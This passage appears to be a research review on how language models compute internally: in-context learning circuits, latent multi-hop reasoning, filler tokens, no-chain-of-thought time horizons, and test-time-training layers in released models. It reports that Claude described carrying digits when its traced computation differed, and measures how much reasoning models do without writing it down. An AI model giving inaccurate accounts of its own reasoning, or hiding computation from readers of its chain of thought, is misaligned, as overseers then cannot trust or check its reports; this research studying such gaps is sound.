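*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most complete causal account of a newly learned mapping. Gao and Gao studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B using prompts with invented labels and up to 12 examples. In a typical prompt, `foo` follows sentences about pleasant experiences, `bar` follows sentences about unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence.

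By their account, each model builds a lookup table as it reads. About 20 attention heads in the middle layers write the category of each example sentence into the activations at its label. The vector at `foo` then contains both the label and the fact that it followed something pleasant. When the model reaches the new sentence, about 90 heads in later layers compare its category with the stored ones and copy the labels whose categories match. Another two dozen heads counteract a bias towards the most recent label.

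If this account is right, the keys should contain the category and the values should contain the label. Gao and Gao tested this with pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. When they swapped `foo` and `bar` throughout, moving only the values at the labels in Qwen's later layers between the prompts accounted for 86% of the effect on the answer. When they kept the labels and replaced one pleasant sentence with an unpleasant one, moving only the keys accounted for 82%. Replacing the pleasant sentence with another pleasant one had almost no effect.

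The circuit also depends on early heads that detect whether any label has occurred more than once. Without a repeat, the lookup heads attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. The models retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per category, 60 to 80% with two and 96% with six. They could still retrieve a label that occurred only once if other labels in the prompt repeated. This pattern is odd for gradient descent, in which each example contributes whether or not another label repeats.

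In other ways, the lookup resembles a single step of gradient descent. If w starts at 0 in von Oswald and colleagues' layer, each example contributes its answer in proportion to how well its input matches the new one, which is also a lookup, with inputs as keys and answers as values. The two procedures differ from the second step on, when gradient descent replaces the answers with the remaining errors. The values in Gao and Gao's circuit are the labels themselves, and Gao and Gao describe no stage that computes an error from a provisional answer and learns from it.

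The circuit can learn new names only for categories that the model already represents. It failed on rules based on features such as a word's third letter, however many examples the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing category into the activations by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the circuit worked. The models therefore recognise the idea of pleasantness from pretraining and learn its link to `foo` from the prompt.

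*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) found another case in which examples strengthen a circuit the model already has. Gemma 2-2B has a three-stage circuit for reasoning about abstract patterns. Causal mediation, which measures how much a component contributes to the answer, detected the circuit after a single example, when accuracy was 17%. As the number of examples increased from one to ten, the contribution of individual attention heads grew up to eightfold.

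### Sudden switches

A model's behaviour can change abruptly even when each example has the same effect on the odds. Suppose the model initially assigns a task a probability 1,000 times lower than the alternative, and each example doubles the task's odds. The task's probability is 11% after seven examples, 51% after ten and 89% after 13.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted a version of this model, in which each additional example adds less evidence than the last, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave Llama up to 128 examples of answers from a persona that it would not normally adopt, such as a narcissist. They also steered it by adding a vector to its activations, which in their model changes the prior odds. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities. Llama switched to the persona after fewer examples when the steering towards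 it was stronger.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* applies similar reasoning to small transformers at an earlier stage, when training can lead a model either to memorise tasks or to learn a general method. It explains the switch between these as a trade-off between how well a solution predicts and how complex it is. At any point, the model's behaviour is a weighted average of memorisation and the general method, so a switch need not mean that one has replaced the other.

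Bigelow and colleagues measured learning curves, which are behavioural evidence, and steered the model, which is a causal intervention. They steered it by adding a vector to its activations, calculated as the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. This showed that steering and examples combine in their effect on the answer, but it did not locate a stored probability that the model updates after each example.

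## How many steps can current models compute without writing them down?

Bigelow and colleagues predicted when Llama would switch to a new task, but they didn't find the running odds that their account implies. Intermediate results are easier to look for when they have names. One way to answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is to work out that the state is Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Texas its bridge entity. If a model takes both steps without writing out a chain of thought, it must do so in its activations. This would be an internal subroutine, but it need not involve learning anything from the prompt.

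### Two facts in one forward pass

The answer "Austin" does not show that a model took two steps, because Dallas and Austin occur together in many texts and the model may have learned to associate them directly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues discuss this shortcut in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, along with another, guessing an answer that is common in general. One of their questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" because the actress and the country often appear together in its training text, or because the United States is a frequent answer to questions about countries. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

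Invented facts are a stricter control, because no earlier text can connect them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o by fine-tuning them on invented facts and then asking two-hop questions about those facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, a model that has learned that an invented person lives in Texas may be able to name the capital of her state, although it has never seen her name next to "Austin". If the state and its capital are invented too, the model fails. The successes are good evidence that models can compute two steps without writing them down, but the failures show that a model can know two facts without being able to combine them.

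In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. The models answered questions such as "When was Thierry born?" correctly 97% of the time, but questions such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" only about 1% of the time.

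The researchers then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the pretraining text. In the best condition, accuracy on two-hop questions about these people rose to 76%, even for those left out of the later fine-tuning on questions. For everyone else, it stayed at 1 or 2% in all nine conditions. Accuracy on three-hop questions also stayed at that level for both groups. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so this result is only weak evidence about what much larger models can learn.

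### Facts stored too early in the network

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why such models fail. They trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about invented symbols. It saw every fact on its own, but only some of them combined into two-hop questions. With enough training, it could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions. Learning took longer and was less reliable when the first fact had appeared only on its own. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model never learned to answer.

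To find where the process failed, Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies an activation from the middle of the network by the model's output matrix to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. They could read the bridge entity this way by layer 5. They then replaced this activation with one for the same entity from a different fact. Once the model had learned to answer new two-hop questions, it usually still gave the right answer after the replacement. It had therefore formed a representation of the entity that didn't depend on which fact it came from, and the problem had to be in the second hop.

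In the Dallas example, the lower layers would produce "Texas", and the upper layers would then have to get from Texas to Austin. But the model learned "the capital of Texas is Austin" as a separate fact, with "Texas" in the input, so the lower layers looked up the answer and the upper layers only had to convert "Austin" into an output. When "Texas" appears as an intermediate result, the layers that could look up its capital have already run. In support of this, Zhang and colleagues found that a single linear map could reproduce almost everything the upper layers did with single facts, but was much less accurate for two-hop questions.

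If this explanation is right, running the same layers twice should help, since the first pass could find a state and the second could look up its capital. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and fed the output through them again. This model learned to answer all four kinds of two-hop question.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites similar evidence from pre-trained language models. Biran and colleagues found that these models work out the bridge entity in early layers and take the second hop in later ones. Copying activations from a late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the models' wrong answers. Real facts occur in many contexts, including as the second step in a longer statement. This may be why the fine-tuned models could combine an invented fact with a real one.

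The prompt can supply the facts, so a model doesn't have to store them in its weights. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested this on 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, which he trained from scratch on one to two trillion tokens. Each prompt listed the birth years of three people, followed by three more people who were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. When a prompt stated the requested year directly, the models gave it correctly at least 99% of the time.

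With the extra hop, nearly all the models scored within five points of the 33.3% expected from guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%. A model would get that score if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. Their advantage mostly disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

A transformer of this size can easily represent two lookups in a row, so the models failed because their training didn't produce that ability. Allen-Zhu argues that, in general, whether training can find a solution matters far more than whether the network can represent one. Allen-Zhu recommends including reasoning examples early in pretraining, and expects that larger models may learn the two-hop task. The models' failure also makes it less likely that models of this scale learn to fine-tune an auxiliary model internally, because that would take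 a far longer chain of dependent operations, which the model would have to learn from ordinary text.

### Recall, addition and rhyme in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced several multi-step computations in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers that uses millions of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers followed how the active features influence each other on a given prompt, formed a hypothesis about the computation, and tested it by changing those features in Claude itself.

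The question about Dallas activated features for Texas, which strengthened features for the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using both this shortcut and the two-step route. Both lead to "Austin", so checking only the answer could not have distinguished them.

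Claude's addition was less sequential than the method taught in schools. To add 36 and 59, it used two pathways at once. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which was evidently not the computation the researchers had traced.

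In the third case, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the line break, and Claude then wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted features for "green", the line ended in "green". The planned word therefore influenced the words before it. Claude writes each of these words in a separate forward pass, and every pass can attend to the activations stored at the line break.

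The interventions make these cases stronger evidence than probe results alone. But Lindsey and colleagues obtained a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a position attends to one piece of text over another. That would be a serious gap in a search for internal learning, because attention does the learning in most of the constructions.

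### What models do with filler tokens

A chain of thought gives a model more computation and a place to write down intermediate results. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, provide extra computation without the written results. They give the model more positions to compute in, but no additional layers in sequence. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no benefit. A year later, Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use filler tokens, but only with training designed for the purpose.

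More recent models benefit without such training. As Brauer and colleagues recount, Ryan Greenblatt gave Gemini 3 Pro three-hop questions followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. Its accuracy rose from 18% to 34%. To find out what happens during the filler, Brauer and colleagues turned to two large models whose weights are public, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. These are the accuracies in per cent without filler and with it:

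| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one fact | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Add two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Two-hop question about letters | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

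Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as one would expect, since those positions can't attend to the question. Not all large models benefit consistently, as Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter questions and not at all on addition.

The equations are the clearest example of a chain, because each value depends on the one before. In the example, the model has to go from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and position while DeepSeek V3 solved 500 such problems. Without filler, the values appeared at the answer position, with later values in later layers. With 25 dots as filler, they appeared in the same layer order but spread across the dots. When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before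 the position where it was written.

Filler therefore seems to give the model more room for its ordinary computation, but not more steps. So DeepSeek must already have had enough layers for the additional problems it solved with filler. The main limit for problems of this size was something other than the number of layers, perhaps the difficulty of keeping several numbers apart at a single position.

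In the task with two facts, the model can do different steps at different positions. For the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number, 74, would typically be readable at the first few dots and the second, 6, at later ones. The sum, 80, would appear in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered incorrectly, the two numbers were usually still readable but the sum was not, which means it had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

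The researchers could also recover intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They summed the logit-lens readings across the filler and subtracted what was common to all the prompts. On the equations DeepSeek solved correctly, the middle value (81 in the example) was among the two highest-ranked numbers 82% of the time.

### Transplanting the intermediate values

A value that can be read from the filler positions may not affect the answer, so Brauer and colleagues also tested whether these values did, using patching. Each position passes information to later ones through its keys and values. The researchers ran the model on one question, saved the keys and values at the filler positions, and inserted them while the model was answering another. For example, the first question might ask for Schubert's age at death (31) plus 93, and the second for Mozart's (35) plus 93. If the model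 relies on the age stored in the filler, the inserted keys and values should push its answer from 128 towards 124.

With 100 dots, the transplant raised the other question's answer from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers. In the systems of equations, it rose from 236th to 15th. But the model gave that answer only 13% of the time in the first task and 6% in the second. On the equations, the transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but usually not to the other question's answer. The filler affects the answer, but the model doesn't depend on it alone. It can still attend directly to the original question, whose activations the transplant left unchanged.

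The model might instead be copying the other question's finished answer, which the transplanted filler may contain along with the intermediate value. A more selective transplant makes this less likely. On the task with two facts and 50 dots, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable had 93% of the effect of transplanting the whole filler region. Transplanting the other 41 positions had a much smaller effect, although they probably included those just before the answer, where the sum appears. So the model seems to take the stored number and add to it.

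This is about as close as research on large models has come to showing an internal subroutine step by step. The researchers knew the intermediate values in advance, read them out with the model's output matrix (the logit lens), and changed the answer by moving them. But they chose tasks whose intermediate values have names, and the logit lens can't detect results that don't correspond to words or numbers in the vocabulary.

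### How long a task can take

These experiments follow single chains of a few steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and its collaborators tried to measure how much models can do in a wider range of tasks. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026) reports tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, which included mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

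They used the time a person needs, with paper and a calculator, as the measure of a task's difficulty. For some benchmarks they had recorded times or ran small trials of their own. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times. They then fitted a curve for each model that relates its success rate to this time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t = h, the ratio t/h is 1, so the model succeeds half the time.

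GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Across all the models since 2019, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). As a check, Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini needed to solve it. Without writing anything, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and by this measure the horizon doubled every 437 days. Earlier research found that with written reasoning, the horizon on software tasks doubled every 182 days. Most of the progress since GPT-4 has therefore come from the reasoning that models write out.

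In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had earlier estimated a similar horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of nine months. This doubling time is shorter than the later estimate but well within its interval. Greenblatt used only mathematics problems, and Opus 4.5 estimated how long they would take a typical participant in the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Most adults would take longer, so the two horizons are less comparable than they seem.

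The horizon has since risen sharply. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the same benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the tasks were too easy to show the task length at which its success rate falls to half. A direct fit to the questions with short answers gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave nine minutes. The researchers' best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, and Britain's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using mathematics tasks alone. Both estimates are well above the roughly four minutes expected from the earlier rate of doubling.

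The exact horizon depends heavily on these assumptions, but the improvement itself does not. These are some of the scores without written reasoning, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Lookups with up to ten hops | 63 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle | 3 | 15 |

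Allen-Zhu's models could barely manage two hops, while Astra made no mistakes with ten. Ten hops do not necessarily take ten sequential steps, because doubling works for chains of lookups too. Filler also helped Astra in competition mathematics, where counting to 500 raised its score by a further 12 points. On one test of strategic reasoning, however, even counting to ten lowered its score by 14 points.

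Astra's design may be one reason for the jump. According to Forkast, it uses "recurrent depth", meaning it can run layers repeatedly before producing a token. Repeating layers also allowed Zhang and colleagues' small model to chain its facts. But without a version of Astra that lacks recurrence, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the improvement comes from recurrence rather than other changes in training.

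### Why a time horizon is not a number of steps

A horizon of three minutes does not mean that a model does the equivalent of three minutes of human reasoning. People are slow at some things that a network does in parallel, and they may need several minutes for a question that a model can answer from memory. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks include some factual recall. On individual benchmarks where a fit was possible, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a task about detecting sabotage, with a median of two to three minutes.

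In the fit with the imaginary benchmarks, s is about 0.55, so success falls off slowly as tasks get longer, with no sharp limit at the horizon. On this curve, Astra has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person about a minute and a half, and a 26% chance on tasks that take two hours.

A network's design is a more direct guide to how many sequential steps it can compute. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure based on design, as a proxy for how much serial reasoning a model can do without putting it into words. Such a measure gives an upper limit, whereas a time horizon reflects what a model has learned to do with the steps available.

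### Intermediate values are not an inner model

A model that uses its layers to solve equations is not necessarily training anything. The intermediate results in these experiments, such as Texas, the number 81 and a planned rhyme, each apply to a single question. To fine-tune internally, a model would also have to represent an auxiliary model's parameters, adjust them in response to errors on the examples, and then use them on new inputs.

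In the equations, the prompt supplies the rule "multiply by 2 and subtract 21", and the model applies it to 51. The model doesn't change the rule after getting 81, and it wouldn't correct the rule if the result were wrong. But with `1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →`, the model has to find the rule. If it did this by internal fine-tuning, its activations would contain a series of provisional multipliers.

Brauer and colleagues included five solved examples in every prompt, and 70 to 90% of the attention from the answer position went to these examples and the general instructions. The models may well have learned something from them, such as the format of the answer. But the transplants involved only the filler after the question, and the researchers looked only for values needed to answer the question. The logit lens would probably not have revealed an auxiliary model anyway, because no word or number in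 the vocabulary stands for a row of a weight matrix.

The time horizons provide even less evidence about learning, because they are based only on whether answers are correct. Many of the tasks don't require learning a new rule, and a longer horizon could come from better recall or more efficient arithmetic.

The experiments do show that large models can carry results from one step to the next in their activations, which internal fine-tuning would also require. But these chains are shorter than the ones fine-tuning would need. The longest that Brauer and colleagues followed has five values, including the number given in the question. For one gradient step on GPT-2, TinT has to carry activations forward through 12 layers and gradients back through the same 12, with each stage depending on the last.

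## What do models built to update themselves while reading show?

Designers can build a learning procedure into a language model instead of relying on the model to acquire one during training. In several recent architectures, some layers each contain a small memory that is trained as the model reads, usually with one gradient step per token. The designers mainly want to save computation. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every token and compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the storage and the work per token both grow with the length of the text. A fixed-size memory keeps both constant, but it can't hold everything.

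### The delta rule

The memory is a matrix S, which should return the value v when the layer multiplies it by the key k. Half the squared error measures how far off it is:

L(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖²

The gradient of this loss is (Sk − v)kᵀ, so a step of size β gives

S ← S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

This is the delta rule, which goes back to work by Widrow and Hoff in 1960. For example, if S = (0, 0), k = (1, 0), v = 2 and β = 0.5, the memory returns 0 for k, the error is −2, and S becomes (1, 0). When the same pair comes again, the memory returns 1, the error is −1, and S becomes (1.5, 0), so the memory now returns 1.5 for k. It still returns 0 for the key (0, 1), because each step changes S only in the direction of k. But it returns 0.9 for (0.6, 0.8), which is partly similar to k, so pairs with similar keys interfere.

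Linear attention can use the same kind of memory with a simpler update, S ← S + βvkᵀ. In the example, its stored answer would be 1, then 2, then 3, and would keep growing with every repetition. This update is also gradient descent, on the loss −vᵀSk, but that loss has no minimum, and the update doesn't depend on what the memory already returns. The delta rule's update depends on the error, so it stops when the error reaches zero.

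*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026), which covers the whole family of methods, calls the numbers in such a memory "fast weights" and the ordinary weights, which stay fixed during use, "slow weights". In the terms used so far, S belongs to the activations, because it starts afresh with every text. The slow weights compute k, v and often β from the current token. Pretraining therefore determines what the memory stores and how strongly, but the model doesn't have to learn the update rule.

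Each such layer makes 1,000 updates while reading a text of 1,000 tokens, whereas each extra gradient step in TinT requires more layers. The computer can also merge many updates into one instead of running them one at a time, as in the doubling trick for linear models.

### The mesa-layer

With a β of 0.5, the memory needs several readings to store a pair accurately. In their 2023 paper on sequence prediction, von Oswald and colleagues proposed a layer that avoids this by solving a least-squares problem at every token. It uses the matrix with the lowest total error on all the pairs so far:

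S = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)(Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The small number λ penalises large entries. With λ = 0.1, the stored answer in the example is 2/1.1 = 1.82 after one reading and 4/2.1 = 1.90 after two.

The researchers named the layer the mesa-layer, after "mesa-optimizer", a term for an optimisation procedure that a network acquires through training. They also used it to test their theory. If ordinary transformers approximate least squares over many layers, a layer that solves the problem exactly should improve them. On sequences that followed a linear rule, a single mesa-layer did better than six layers of linear attention. A two-layer network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer did better than every other model they tried, including seven-layer transformers. These results fit the theory but support it only weakly, because least squares is the right method for such sequences and an exact solver should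 win whatever the transformers are doing.

The original layer was slow to train because it updated the inverse matrix token by token, and it had no way to reduce the influence of old entries. Its successor in *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) keeps running totals of the two sums, gradually reduces the weight of old entries, and solves the equations for each token with the conjugate gradient method, using up to 30 steps inside a single layer. An average of about nine steps works as well if the layer stops as soon as the solution is accurate enough. In every layer, one or two heads needed more steps as the text got longer.

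The comparison with ordinary attention is unusually clean. All the models had a billion parameters and read the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, and only the type of layer that combines information across positions differed:

| Model | Average perplexity | Recall from the text (%) | Word scrambling, 100 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (delta rule) | 14.05 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet (with forgetting) | 13.87 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
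| MesaNet | 13.79 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer | similar to MesaNet | 52.3 | 7.0 |

MesaNet and the transformer had similar perplexities overall, but MesaNet predicted better over roughly the first 500 tokens and the transformer predicted better later. The transformer was also better at recall, as one would expect, since it keeps every token.

The last column is the closest to in-context learning, because the model had to infer from 100 examples how to restore a scrambled word. MesaNet did best, but all the scores are low. The transformer did better than MesaNet in translation with 50 examples, so the built-in learner did not generally improve learning from examples.

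### A neural network as the memory

A matrix can learn only linear relations. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced it with an arbitrary model f whose weights W the layer trains on the text. For each token vector x, the layer takes a gradient step on

ℓ(W) = ‖f(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x‖²

and outputs f(θ_Q x; W). The matrices θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q are slow weights that play the part of the key, value and query matrices. With a plain linear f and an update after every token, this is the delta rule again. In the version called TTT-MLP, f is a neural network with two layers.

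Training such a model involves two loops. The inner loop adjusts W while the model reads one text. The outer loop is ordinary pretraining, which adjusts the slow weights, the starting value of W, and the step size so that the whole model predicts the next token well after the inner updates. It does this by backpropagating through the inner gradient steps. Pretraining therefore determines the task the inner model trains on.

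Sun and colleagues tested whether it matters that each step builds on earlier ones. In one version of a 125-million-parameter model, they computed the gradients for all 2,048 tokens at the starting weights, which amounts to a single large step, and perplexity was 14.05. Computing new gradients after every 16 tokens lowered perplexity to 12.35, the largest improvement from any of their changes. They also measured the inner loss directly in this model. A gradient step reduced it, and the loss with the updated W fell further below the loss with the starting W as the text went on.

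They then compared test-time training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with a transformer and Mamba, another design with a fixed-size memory. On texts of 2,000 tokens, the version with a linear f performed about as well as both. On texts of 8,000 tokens, it beat Mamba. On texts of up to 32,000 tokens, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after 16,000 tokens, while the transformer and both test-time training models kept improving. The version with a neural network as f predicted better than the linear version at every size, but it needed more computation, which cancelled out the advantage on short texts.

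Their framework is broad enough to include ordinary attention. They prove that softmax attention is equivalent to a layer whose "learner" stores all its examples and outputs an average weighted by similarity. By that definition, every transformer learns while it reads. But this learner has no parameters to adjust and never computes an error, so the equivalence is not evidence that transformers fine-tune themselves internally.

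### Training part of the main network

A model can update some of its existing weights instead of adding a separate memory. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) does this with a transformer whose attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the system computes the ordinary next-token loss, backpropagates it through the last quarter of the network's blocks, and updates a feed-forward layer in each. A second feed-forward layer in each of these blocks stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

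With 3 billion parameters and 164 billion tokens of training, this model predicted books slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and it kept its lead up to 128,000 tokens. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba 2 did worse relative to full attention as the texts got longer. At 128,000 tokens, the self-updating model also ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention. But it was very poor at retrieving details. Both it and the full-attention model always found a pass key in a text of 8,000 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens, full attention succeeded 99% of the time and the self-updating model 6%. The self-updating model had evidently learned what helps prediction in general, but had lost almost every individual fact outside its attention window.

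How much these updates help depends heavily on the starting weights. In a small experiment without attention, updates barely improved the predictions of a network that had ordinary pretraining. A network whose pretraining had prepared it for the updates predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention. The auxiliary models in TinT had only ordinary pretraining, which may be one reason a few gradient steps helped them so little.

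Updating a whole model in this way takes a lot of computation. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) calculates that one full gradient step on a text of 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens. The step also changes the keys and values for the whole text, so the model must recompute them. The paper's method updates only the query matrices, so the stored keys and values remain valid.

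*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) updates the output matrix of existing feed-forward layers, which leaves the architecture unchanged. According to *Select-TTT* (2026), its loss rewards agreement between the layer's output and a target that contains information about the next token. For a target v and an input z to the matrix W, this loss is −v·(Wz), so each step adds a multiple of vzᵀ, whatever W already contains. Like linear attention, this method accumulates associations without correcting errors. A method called "test-time training" therefore doesn't necessarily check the model's predictions.

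Other variants differ mainly in what they store and where. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds a small set of fast weights to selected feed-forward layers and uses the model's own activation at the next position as the target. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), all layers read from and write to a shared memory.

### Released models with delta-rule layers

The delta rule has moved from experiments into large open-weight models. When Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-Next in September 2025, vLLM (2025), a project that makes software for running language models, described it as a mix of Gated DeltaNet and full attention. Raschka's *hybrid attention* describes the pattern as three Gated DeltaNet blocks followed by one attention block. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post written with members of the Qwen team, reports that the design remained in use from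 Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8.

The team's report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), gives the equations. Before each update, the layer multiplies S by a number α between 0 and 1, so that old content fades, and then applies the delta rule. With α = 0.9, the stored answer in the example would be 1 after the first reading, fade to 0.9, and rise to 1.45 after the second. The layer computes both α and β from the current token.

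The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses a variant called Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Kimi Linear*. It has a separate fading rate for each dimension of the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that it reduces to Gated DeltaNet if all the rates are equal. Moonshot's largest model with these layers is Kimi K3, which the company's announcement (Kimi, 2026) ranks behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance but ahead of the other models tested.

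| Model | Released | Parameters (active per token) | Delta-rule layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 80 billion (3 billion) | three in four |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | 48 billion (3 billion) | three in four |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 69 of 93 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 125 billion (6 billion), plus 51 billion in lookup tables | 36 of 48 |

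All four also have attention layers that can retrieve individual tokens. For Kimi Linear, Moonshot compared different ratios of delta-rule layers to attention layers, using the same amount of compute for each. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) reports that three delta-rule layers for each attention layer worked best, and that equal numbers did almost as well.

Both developers report that the mixture beats full attention. Zhang and colleagues found this on every task they evaluated, using the same training recipe for both designs. The Qwen team trained three models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 480 billion tokens. Across nine benchmarks, the model with full attention averaged 49.9%, and the one with Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers averaged 53.8%. The third model averaged 51.2% with ordinary attention limited to the last 128 tokens in those layers, so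 about a third of the gain doesn't require a learning rule. The rest may not all come from the delta rule, because Gated DeltaNet layers have other parts that the alternatives lack. The Qwen team also cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

### Thousands of tiny learners

These models do contain a learning procedure, in a narrow sense. Their delta-rule layers take a gradient step at every token, and the intermediate results are easy to find because they are the successive values of the state matrix S. But each layer only learns to map keys to values, and pretraining determines what those represent. Given `1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →`, a layer would learn to multiply by three only if its keys represented the inputs and its values represented the answers.

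The Qwen layers also scale every key to length 1. A key consisting only of the number would be the same for 1 and 2, so the network would have to encode quantities in some other way. It might instead use S to record which tokens occurred together and handle the rule in its attention layers. Patching S between two prompts with different multipliers could distinguish these possibilities, which benchmark scores can't do.

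Each of the learners is much smaller than TinT's auxiliary transformer. In K3, each head of a delta-rule layer has a memory of 128 × 128 numbers, or 16,384 in total, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. TinT's auxiliary models have about 125 million weights, more than 7,000 times as many.

Kimi K3's model card lists 96 heads per layer, so its 69 delta-rule layers contain 6,624 of these memories, with about 109 million numbers in total. That is close to the size of GPT-2, but the memories don't form a single model. Each takes its gradient step on its own error, and during reading no error passes between memories the way it does between the layers of TinT's auxiliary model. However, K3 can make a million updates while reading a text that fills its context window, far more than TinT's few steps.

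Tandon and colleagues' method is closer to TinT in this respect. In their 760-million-parameter model, it trains 88 million weights by passing one error back through six blocks. But the software that runs the model performs this backpropagation, whereas TinT uses transformer layers to do it.

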